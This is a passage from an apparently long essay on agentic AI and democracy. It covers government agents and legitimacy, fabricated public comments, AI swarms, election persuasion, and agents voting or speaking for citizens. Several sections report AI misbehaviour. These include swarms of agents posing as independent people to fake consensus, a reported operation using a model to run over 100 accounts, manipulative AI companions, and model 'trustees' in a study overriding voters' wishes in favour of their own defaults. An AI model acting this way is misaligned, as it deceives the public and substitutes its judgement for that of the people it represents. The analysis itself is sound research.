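An administration could obey every law and still make decisions that nobody can explain. Timcke (2025) argues that agentic AI threatens the legitimacy of public power for this reason. For Timcke, legitimate decisions require equality before the law, the consent of the governed and sufficient justification. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Citizens should be able to understand how a public body reached a decision and who is responsible for it.
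2. Agents are opaque, and even their developers often cannot trace why they acted as they did.
3. Developers, deployers and users all contribute to what an agent does, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible.
4. Requiring a person's approval may not solve these problems, because people who approve many requests stop examining them.

The third step is the responsibility gap again. Legislators can largely close it by deciding in advance who must answer for an agent's actions. The other three steps raise different problems.

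The first step cannot require complete understanding. Timcke accepts that people can trust institutions without full knowledge, but also writes that there can be no informed consent without comprehension. Human government would fail that test too, because few citizens understand the tax code and nobody can see what a caseworker was thinking. It is more reasonable to demand a stated reason that the person affected can check and contest.

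For some decisions, an agent can give reasons that the person affected can check. Suppose a council's agent suspends a tenant's benefit because her file contains no current proof of her rent. She can check the rule and her file without knowing what happened inside the model. Checking is harder if the agent decides that she had no "good cause" for missing a deadline. The model can write a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that judgement, and she cannot tell whether it would have accepted the same excuse from someone else.

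The council can, however, test software in a way that it cannot test a caseworker, who would remember the file. It can run her file through the model a hundred times, changing only her name or nationality. A test like this might have exposed the Dutch system's treatment of foreign-sounding names before it harmed anyone. Opacity is therefore a stronger objection to an agent that nobody outside the government is allowed to test than to agents in general.

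The fourth step matters most in practice because governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will make the decision. Timcke and Rozenshtein both warn that this person can end up approving the system's output without scrutiny, but neither measures how often this happens. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience, but this is only a rough guide to how officials would behave.

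Workload may matter more than habit. An official who has to approve 300 decisions in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each. That is long enough to read an agent's summary but probably not the claimant's file, so the agent would largely determine what the official knows about the case. A public body could test how well its officials check recommendations by adding some deliberately wrong ones to the queue and counting how many they catch. It would need to run the test in a practice system or have a safeguard that stops the wrong decisions from taking effect.

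Timcke also recommends making agents' actions traceable, interruptible and, where possible, reversible. The council could, for instance, keep paying the tenant until someone has decided her appeal. This would limit the harm from a bad decision even if the official who approved it had not read the file. This safeguard would not help in the prison case, where the damage was permanent.

### What governments have put to work

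Governments have announced much more autonomy than their first systems seem to have. The most ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates. Because the country is a federation of hereditary monarchies, the plan can't show how agents affect an elected government. In April 2026, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making." The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. This incentive is questionable because a minister judged on speed has less reason to report that a system does not work.

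The first four agents followed in May. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them in modest terms, mostly as help for staff. That month the cabinet also approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that officials were still working on the technology and data infrastructure.

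Albania's Diella has had more publicity because the government presents it as a virtual minister against corruption. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the new procurement model by the Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama says that work on the new electronic system is only about to begin. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect the documents themselves. It would also oversee technical specifications, cost limits and the evaluation of bids. The government says that people will continue to make the decisions, although Diella's title suggests that software awards public contracts. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja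 Ibrahimaj*.

| System | What it does, or is meant to do | Does it answer, draft or decide? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE procurement agent | Helps staff find suppliers and speeds up their procedures | Assists staff |
| UAE tax audit agent | Verifies data and supports tax reviews | Assists auditors; the launch announcement mentions no power to set a tax bill |
| UAE customer service agent | Finds information for staff who deal with the public | Answers staff |
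| UAE technical support agent | Manages IT services and helps technicians | May act within IT systems; the limits are unclear |
| Diella in Albanian procurement | Would compile company files and support each stage of a tender | Would assist; people would decide |
| DOGE's use of Llama 2 | Reviewed and classified employees' emails | Classified text |

There are few results to assess. The announcement of the four Emirati agents gives no error rates or numbers of successful appeals. Rama cites a fall in Albanian tenders without open competition, from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest year, but this happened before the new system existed, so the system cannot have caused it. The hope that software will be harder to corrupt than officials also depends on who builds it. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian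 news report on findings by a network of investigative journalists.

None of these descriptions shows that an agent is making final decisions about a citizen's rights, so the obedience argument is still mostly a warning about what governments might build. The legitimacy argument applies sooner, because an assistant that selects what an official reads can influence a decision without formal power to make it.

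### Surveillance and the indirect routes

Agents could also let a state watch people more closely. Cameras and facial recognition already collect far more data than officials can review, and Rozenshtein cites a US military programme in which 20 people using AI do work that once required 2,000. Lazar and Cuéllar worry that agents could search many sources at once and then act against the people they identify. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts proceedings against all of them. This would have the advantage of treating like cases alike. But legislators often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials will pursue only serious cases, so enforcing the law in every case could punish people far more severely than they intended. A legislature could reduce the penalties before such a system is introduced.

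Agents could also contribute to democratic decline less directly. If they replace many office workers, inequality may rise and voters may turn to leaders who promise drastic remedies that would curtail democratic freedoms. Lazar and Cuéllar point to the American towns that lost manufacturing jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization, though they acknowledge that earlier predictions of mass unemployment from computers were wrong. Agents could also help attackers disable payment systems, government records or election technology, and a leader could use such an attack to justify emergency powers that outlast it. However, agents might also help defenders find weaknesses first. Both paths to decline are plausible, but each depends on several later developments, including how governments share the gains from automation and whether courts and legislatures insist that emergency powers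 end.

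## Agents in elections, lobbying and public debate

Agents can also affect democracy from outside government. Because they can write, reply and fill in forms, they can take part when citizens write to their representatives, companies lobby regulators and campaigns argue with voters.

### What agents add to bots and generated text

Campaigns used automated accounts before they had language models. The University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* (2026) reports on a study that found bots amplified campaign messages and influenced which issues gained attention in Ohio's 2022 midterm election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that older operations depended on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Chat models then made new wording very easy to produce, but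 a person still had to post or submit it.

| | Scripted bot | Text from a chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Repeats a template | New each time | New each time |
| Replies | Follows a script | A person has to pass them on | Reads and answers them |
| Change of plan | A person rewrites the script | A person decides | The model can try something else |
| Co-ordination | Accounts post on a shared schedule | None | Agents can share findings and divide the work |
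| Official forms | Needs a program for each form | A person submits the text | Can complete most online forms |

The chatbots that some campaigns use to text voters fall between the last two columns, because they carry on a conversation but don't have to do anything else. An agent could find an open consultation, file a comment and answer a follow-up question from staff. It would still need many names and email addresses to pass for many different people.

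### The signal argument

If 200 residents write to a council about a bus route, councillors learn something about what residents want. The worry about agents is that such letters will stop being informative:

1. Institutions treat letters, comments, signatures and posts as evidence of what citizens want.
2. These messages are evidence because sending one takes effort, so people who don't care rarely bother.
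3. Agents remove the effort.
4. The messages therefore lose their value as evidence.

*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) attributes a version of the first premise to the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. Lawmakers and agencies respond to the messages they receive, so someone who can generate many fake messages can influence them.

Because writing a letter takes effort, a council can use the letters it receives to judge both how many people care about an issue and how strongly. Suppose 200 residents feel strongly about a bus route and another 3,000 mildly agree with them. If a letter takes half an hour to write, perhaps only the 200 will write. If each resident's agent can write one from a one-line instruction, 3,200 letters may arrive, and the council can no longer tell who feels strongly. But it has heard from 3,200 people, including some who never had the time or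 confidence to write. If a bus company runs agents under 3,200 invented names, the council learns only what the company wants.

### Who counts the messages

US federal agencies are a partial exception to the first premise. They must invite and consider public comments on proposed rules, but Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require them to consider how many they receive. A comment can matter because it contains a good argument or a useful measurement.

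*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compiles 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses language models to match them to the parts of each rule and to the agencies' replies. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They directly took up the wording of 10.8% of comments matched to provisions they later revised, and 26% of those matched to newly added provisions. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused a change, since the agency may have heard the same proposal elsewhere. But it does suggest that agencies look for substantive content, and the soundness of a technical objection doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent files it.

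AI assistance could still change which objections agencies hear. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how proposed rules should change, only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models' feedback was broader and included fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. One model agreed with only 26% of the unions' claims. Giving the models a persona did not remove the skew. A union that supplies its own evidence may well get a better draft, so the result mainly applies to people who rely on the model for their arguments.

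Journalists and elected boards do pay attention to the total number of comments. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a 2026 proposal about federal grants as a measure of public interest, but the true count was about 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). The government's website had let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one total from 310 to more than a million by the next day without needing AI.

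### How reliable the messages were before

Large campaigns often failed to meet the ideal in the second premise. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules against internet providers favouring some kinds of traffic over others. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake and that a broadband industry campaign paid for millions of them.

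New York's attorney general established this from internal emails, bank records and invoices. Some contractors had copied the details of people who had signed up for something else, and another used names from a data breach, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. One company produced over a million comments with a text-generation program, years before ChatGPT. Firms involved in the broadband campaign had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns. Fraud in those campaigns produced over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials, according to the attorney general's release, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Issues Report* (2021).

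Ordinary campaigns had also made comment counts harder to interpret. Marcum and Paine found that the main federal website published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals with very large, organised responses account for much of the total. Most of those years came before capable agents existed, so agents cannot explain most of the growth.

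The number of comments in a large federal consultation was already weak evidence of public opinion, and agents remove one of the remaining ways to correct the count. Staff can group form letters by their near-identical wording and treat them as one argument with many signatures. A language model can word every letter differently, so this method may count one campaign as thousands of separate comments. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators had caught the net neutrality scheme because it was relatively crude.

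Grouping public comments by argument instead of wording would help agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to do this and counting form letters as a sign of public interest, but not as independent technical evidence. It also proposes flagging near-duplicates generated by one organisation. Grouping should work regardless of who wrote the comments. Flagging is harder because the agency has to know that one organisation sent them. A fake campaign that the agency misses would still inflate the measure of public interest.

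### The campaign against a clean-air rule

Small public bodies are more vulnerable because they normally receive few messages. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board usually receives only a handful of public comments on an item.

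GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* report, gives the best account of what happened. The agency's cyber-security team asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written the messages. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample of all the supposed senders, the share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

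The *Times* report also does not make clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers help with composing letters, and the company's chief executive described "grueling work" to reach more than half a million people. If the campaign did reach that many, it produced about one message for every 25 people contacted, so most of the messages could have come from real people. *Planning Magazine* refers to "AI agents", but the *Times* report does not establish that agents took part or that AI wrote every message.

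The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision is also stronger than the evidence, although agency insiders thought the messages almost certainly influenced it. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rule, about 250 people joined the meeting, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But one changed vote would have produced a tie, so the messages could have mattered even if they persuaded only one member. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general and other prosecutors to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

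An agent would make such a campaign cheaper, since writing 20,000 letters at half an hour each would take a person 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. An agent could also answer the agency's verification emails if its operator controlled the email addresses. If the campaign used real residents' addresses, as this one apparently did in at least three cases, the residents would still receive the emails and could deny having written the letters.

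### Petitions and ballot initiatives

In many places, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI will make these votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting proposals, organising signature collection and tailoring messages to each voter. Altman values citizen initiatives as "safety valves" but worries that they will come too fast for people to discuss them, and that campaigns will no longer need civic groups to build support.

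The essay illustrates this with an imagined European vote in 2029. An AI system finds public anger about immigration, drafts a law on mass deportation, and directs volunteers to likely supporters. It gathers the required signatures in days, and the law passes with 58% of the vote. This system would be an agent, since it plans and adapts over many steps. The examples from past elections involve generated content instead, such as a fake recording of a Slovak candidate in 2023. Altman says only that this recording may have affected the result.

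Agents weaken petition signatures less than comments as a signal of public opinion, because a petition usually needs the names of registered voters, which officials can check against a register. An agent can find people who will sign, but it can't lawfully sign for them. If agents make finding signers much easier, a legislature could require more signatures or a longer period of debate before the vote. Requiring more signatures would make it harder for volunteers without such tools to get a measure on the ballot.

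### Swarms and false agreement

Posts on social media are easier to fake than petition signatures, since most sites require little proof of who is posting. In *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep persistent identities and memories, co-ordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such agents could join a local parents' group under twenty names, talk about school lunches for months, and then start agreeing with one another about a candidate.

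The main danger they describe is false consensus. People tend to give weight to an opinion that many others seem to have reached independently. If every pair of n judgements has the same correlation r, together they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand posts contain about as much information as ten independent posts, so a reader who takes them for a thousand separate opinions will be far too confident. Ordinary online opinion isn't independent either, because people copy one another, but a swarm can be deliberately designed to look independent.

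Swarms of AI agents could do other damage without changing anyone's opinion. They could drive an official or journalist out of public life with harassment that looks spontaneous. They could also fill the web with false stories for future language models to learn from. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already seems to publish for this purpose, since its many duplicate sites attract few human readers.

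The *Science* article presents an argument rather than experimental results, and it treats these harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond. Its main historical example gives some reason for doubt. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's 2016 influence operation, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of human-run operations. AI would help if those operations were limited by too few posts or clumsy writing, but it would help less if most people never see or trust strangers' posts.

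Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by October 2026 there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while AI translates, varies the messages and maintains false identities. The closest documented case fits this description. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* reports that Anthropic found an operation that used Claude to write political content and manage more than 100 accounts that spread it. Managing accounts goes beyond generating text, but the case doesn't show that the model chose the campaign's aims or that the campaign changed opinions.

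### What researchers measured in the 2026 midterms

Most of the evidence from the US midterm elections in November 2026 concerns generated content and chatbots. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers the figure an underestimate. Campaigns adopted the technology quickly, but these figures do not measure whether the advertisements worked better than others.

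Only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a report from a meeting of researchers held days before the vote. People mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the election, and much less often whom to vote for. In one audit, answers about where, when and how to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, but they were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5% to 8% is high for information that people rely on to vote.

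Iranian operatives also used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and real news outlets published some of them, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). In Texas, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The chatbots were not part of the plan, but voters may trust an AI tool's answer more than a stranger's video.

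Campaigns came closest to using agents when they let AI hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes these as experiments to hear from more voters and sometimes persuade them. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that a chatbot may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Neither source reports a measured effect on votes. In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Schneier notes that the most important uses of AI in these elections may not become known until 2027 or later.

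### Conversation, trust and AI companions

A conversation may persuade better than an advertisement, and agents can hold a great many conversations. Lazar and Cuéllar base their argument about AI companions on this difference. Past persuasive technologies sent messages in one direction, and most research finds that political advertising changes few minds, even when it is carefully targeted. People are more open to someone they trust, and they may adopt a view partly to please someone they admire. A person could spend months trying to earn that trust and still fail, so nobody could do it with millions of people. An AI companion can build that trust at almost no extra cost per person.

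They describe three ways someone could use an AI companion to manipulate people. A manipulator could have the companion keep up a relationship with the target, then step in personally at decisive moments. The companion could pose as a human and run the whole relationship. Or someone could knowingly befriend an AI companion, and a later buyer of the company could change what the companion encourages. The last case is the hardest to guard against, because the user's trust was reasonable when she gave it.

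Recent experiments suggest that conversations with AI models can change people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with a model changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than reading a short AI-written message, and around 40% of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had Americans talk to a model that favoured one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects were closer to ten points.

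These were chat models without tools, not agents. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale also doesn't mean that 3.9% of people would change their vote. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas campaigns would have to get voters to talk to their chatbots, and people who dislike a candidate have little reason to do so.

The experiments also support a different explanation from Lazar and Cuéllar's. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the most persuasive models were those whose answers contained the most factual claims, while tailoring messages to the individual added little. Training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These results show that conversation can persuade people without any relationship, but experiments that use a single chat cannot measure the effects of trust that builds up over months.

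There is little direct evidence about companions. Lazar and Cuéllar cite early findings that people become strongly attached to them, which makes manipulation possible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how effective it would be and that a realistic experiment could be seriously unethical. A chat model with a record of earlier conversations could do much of what they fear without being a full agent. An agent could also start conversations, follow the user's life through her email and choose when to raise a political subject.

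### Objections to the fears about elections

**Votes are hard to change.** Lazar and Cuéllar accept this and suspect that agents' most important effects will not be on elections. Close contests are a partial exception, because if one voter in 200 switches candidates, the margin changes by one percentage point. But the objection hardly affects the signal argument, because a campaign that sends fake comments to a regulator only has to change the regulator's impression of what citizens think.

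**Rivals will adopt the same tools.** An advantage in one election often disappears by the next because the other side copies it, but it can still matter in the meantime. Schneier (2025), in *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, expected one party to use AI far more than the other in 2026, and Republicans seemed better placed to do so. Xinhua reports that by the time of the vote, groups on both left and right were studying how to influence AI models' answers about candidates, so the gap may have been small in at least this area.

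When both sides use the same tactics, this also offsets less of the harm in public comments than in campaign advertising. If each side of the clean-air dispute had sent 20,000 fabricated letters, neither would have gained an advantage, but the board would have known even less about residents' views.

R Street's *AI and Elections* notes that AI affected the 2024 US election far less than many people had feared. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary of an Oxford symposium by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, describes the evidence of AI's effects on the information environment as "limited and mixed". However, those fears were mostly about fake content, which was already plentiful. Agents would also reduce the labour of distributing it, replying to people and completing procedures. Whether that labour was what limited earlier campaigns has not been tested outside the laboratory.

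### Disclosure and proof of being human

Since 2019, California has required bots that try to influence people about politics or commerce to identify themselves as bots. Disclosure helps a voter who is texting with an honest campaign, and it does not stop the campaign from speaking. But by default, many agent products don't disclose that they are AI, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore the rule. The law may also be hard to apply to the clean-air campaign, because the campaign's messages arrived as emails from named residents, not as posts by a bot.

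Publishers can attach a cryptographic signature to a photograph or video to show where it came from, but Simon and colleagues note that text has no equivalent. Platforms could instead look for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend. Platforms would not have to judge whether a post is true, but they might flag real protesters, who often post the same thing at the same time. Swarms of AI agents could also learn to behave less uniformly.

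The opposite approach is to have people prove they are human. In the designs that protect privacy best, an issuer checks once, for example with a passport, that someone is a person who doesn't already have a credential. Her phone can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also creates a single pseudonym for each site, different from the others, so she can't open a thousand accounts on one site and two sites can't easily match her accounts.

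Such credentials would make it much harder to invent 20,000 residents. But they would not show that a person wrote or even read what appeared under her pseudonym, because she could give her credential to an agent or rent it to a campaign. People without documents might lose access, and whoever issues the credentials could refuse them to opponents.

Anonymous speakers bear the greatest risk. A council employee who reports corruption has to trust that the issuer, the website and the software have all kept her identity secret. A mistake could expose her, and she could lose her job or, in a dictatorship, face much worse. Even a well-designed system may discourage people from speaking if they don't understand the cryptography or don't believe the promises. The US Supreme Court recognised the value of anonymity in 1995, when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

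The case for requiring proof is therefore strongest where an institution counts people, as with petitions, and weakest where it assesses arguments or where citizens talk among themselves. To check whether a flood of comments is real, a regulator can take the milder step of accepting every comment, contacting a random sample of the named senders and publishing the result. With 200 replies instead of five, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, although people who never wrote the comments sent in their names might be less likely to answer. Anonymous commenters could still submit arguments, but the regulator would not count them as additional people.

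## Agents acting for citizens: what can be delegated and who controls the delegate

Someone who cares about a bus route but never has time to comment on it might welcome an agent that reads the plans and drafts a comment for her. Lazar and Cuéllar, who describe many of the dangers covered so far, also think agents could help citizens govern themselves. Whether they do depends on which parts of citizenship a person can delegate and who controls the agent.

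### Prosthetics, shields and advocates

People often fail to get what they want because co-ordination takes effort. Individuals make short-term choices that undermine their long-term plans, and groups with a common interest don't organise because their members lack the time. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that agents could take on some of this effort in three roles, which they offer as ideas for experiments.

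A *cognitive prosthetic* helps someone think and plan, either by pursuing a goal she already has or by helping her work out what her goal should be. Suppose a council publishes a 300-page housing plan. A tenant's agent could find the pages that affect her street, set out the arguments on each side, and remind her before the deadline that she had meant to respond. It could also rank what she reads online by her own priorities rather than the platform's, as happens now.

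A *shield* protects a citizen from manipulation and surveillance. It could visit a website for her so that the site's trackers learn little about her, or warn her if a companion app starts steering her towards a candidate. To do this, the shield has to monitor much of what she does, so anyone else who controlled it could use it as a powerful surveillance tool.

An *advocate* asserts her rights or represents her interests. If her landlord threatens a baseless lawsuit to stop her complaining in public, the advocate could explain why the claim is weak and draft a reply. Lazar and Cuéllar expect advocates to be most effective for groups. A tenants' union with 10,000 members could have an agent ask each of them about a proposed rule and group the answers. Its few staff could not do this by telephone.

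### Why an agent may assist but not replace

Lazar and Cuéllar also argue that some democratic tasks belong to people themselves. They build on the political theorist Mark Warren's account of the problems that democratic institutions have to solve:

1. A democracy must include the people entitled to take part, form a shared agenda and reach collective decisions.
2. Part of the value of each task lies in people doing it themselves.
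3. An agent that takes a person's place can produce a result but not that part of the value.
4. Agents may therefore assist people with these tasks but should not replace them.

The second premise needs the most support. For inclusion, the reason is that taking part and being listened to are valuable in themselves. A residents' meeting that hears from a disabled neighbour's agent may get the same information, but it has not included her. For the agenda, the reason is that people who argue with one another sometimes change what they want. Software that finds the best compromise between their existing preferences leaves out that change.

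For decisions, Lazar and Cuéllar rely more on transparency. People on the losing side have a reason to accept a result if they can see how it was reached and challenge it, but hardly anyone can examine a language model in that way. This objection is strong against a system that computes what the public wants, but weaker against personal agents that each cast one vote, because anyone could still count the votes. A voter would, however, have difficulty checking that her own agent had voted as she wished.

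Lazar and Cuéllar accept that citizens already delegate to legislators, parties and lawyers, and they see no decisive reason to keep agents out of every such role. But an elected representative speaks in public under her own name, can change her mind in debate, and faces voters who can compare her record with a rival's. Private agents lack these features unless someone builds them in. However, a citizen can dismiss her agent at any time, whereas she may wait years to vote against a legislator and still be outvoted.

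The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone with two jobs may have no realistic way to take part unless an agent speaks for her. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people discuss a difficult issue, don't solve this. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that assemblies are slow and expensive and involve only a small part of the population at once.

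The best response depends on why she is absent. If the form is too difficult, an agent can help her complete it without replacing her. If she has no free evening, the council could hold the meeting at another time or pay for childcare. A council that receives agent-written opinions from every household may feel less pressure to do either, because it can report full participation even when nobody attends.

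Some people also choose not to vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how abstainers would have voted, in 363 scenarios drawn from national elections and local budget votes. According to the paper, abstaining can be legitimate and can send a powerful message. If software filled in the missing votes in a real election, it would hide a boycott.

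These objections justify letting agents do more than help with forms, at least for people who would otherwise have no say. How much more depends partly on how accurately an agent can infer its user's views.

### How well a model can predict a person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then completed surveys, games played for money and five experiments. The researchers gave a model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. They also had participants repeat the questions two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The table shows results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.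 These results come from the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations matched people about 92% as often as those people matched themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and other papers quote a figure of 85%, which comes from an earlier version of the study. Giving the most common answer every time would score about 75% on the same measure, so both figures are less impressive than they sound. In the games, where participants' choices affected how much money they received, no simulation of this kind did better than assuming everyone made the average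 choice.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.75. A model given no information about the person scored 0.73. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.20, and was lower still on political questions.

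The studies used different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues also tested many unfamiliar questions, while Park and colleagues mostly tested a standard survey. Results on unfamiliar questions are probably a better guide to delegation, because new political proposals keep coming up that nobody has asked the user about.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment in which Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates for president in 2022. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others more accurately than a rule that people on the left or right always prefer their own candidate's proposals. That rule is easy to beat, and the models were early ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Still, the result suggests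 that an agent could express more of what a voter thinks than a single vote for a party does.

**Accuracy varies between groups.** Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Park and colleagues found that giving the model detailed information about people reduced most such gaps. When the model had interviews and surveys, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the best and worst-predicted education groups, compared with 6.9 points when it had only demographic details. The gap by political ideology was 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in how consistently these groups answered. The gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

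This improvement depends on people being willing to tell an agent a lot about themselves, though perhaps less than two hours' worth. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

**Simulated people are also too predictable.** In Park and colleagues' sample, the average correlation between a person's attitudes and general ideology was 0.26, compared with 0.57 in simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in the most detailed ones. Simulated conservatives therefore agree with each other more consistently than real ones do. A government that relied on such simulations would overestimate how divided into camps its citizens are. Simulations can also get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got it right about 84% of the time.

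### Following a citizen's wishes or judging her interests

An agent could also decide that its user is wrong about what is good for her. Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who does what voters want, from a *trustee*, who uses her own judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

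Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of six five-year periods. In the main version, the researchers combined the six scores for each option as

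U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

and the option with the higher total got the vote. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On contested policies such as immigration, models acting as long-term trustees moved towards their default position, the one they took when they had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Across the models, the rate of matching the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, for Democratic profiles. Votes for profiles with incomes under $50,000 also shifted much more than votes for those with incomes over $100,000.

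Trustees moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. This could be a benefit, but the models' defaults already matched expert opinion on all those questions, so the experiment can't separate better judgement from the same drift towards the default. The voters were invented and the models are old, so the figures don't show how current agents would treat real Republicans. They are still a reason to require a user's explicit consent before an agent acts as her trustee.

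A shared bias of this kind is more dangerous than random mistakes. Suppose 60% of citizens support a measure. If agents miscast one in ten votes on each side, recorded support falls to 58% and the measure still passes. If they miscast one in five supporters' votes and no opponents' votes, recorded support falls to 48% and the measure fails. Millions of people may use the same model, so their agents' errors won't necessarily cancel out.

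### Predicting a view and being authorised to express it

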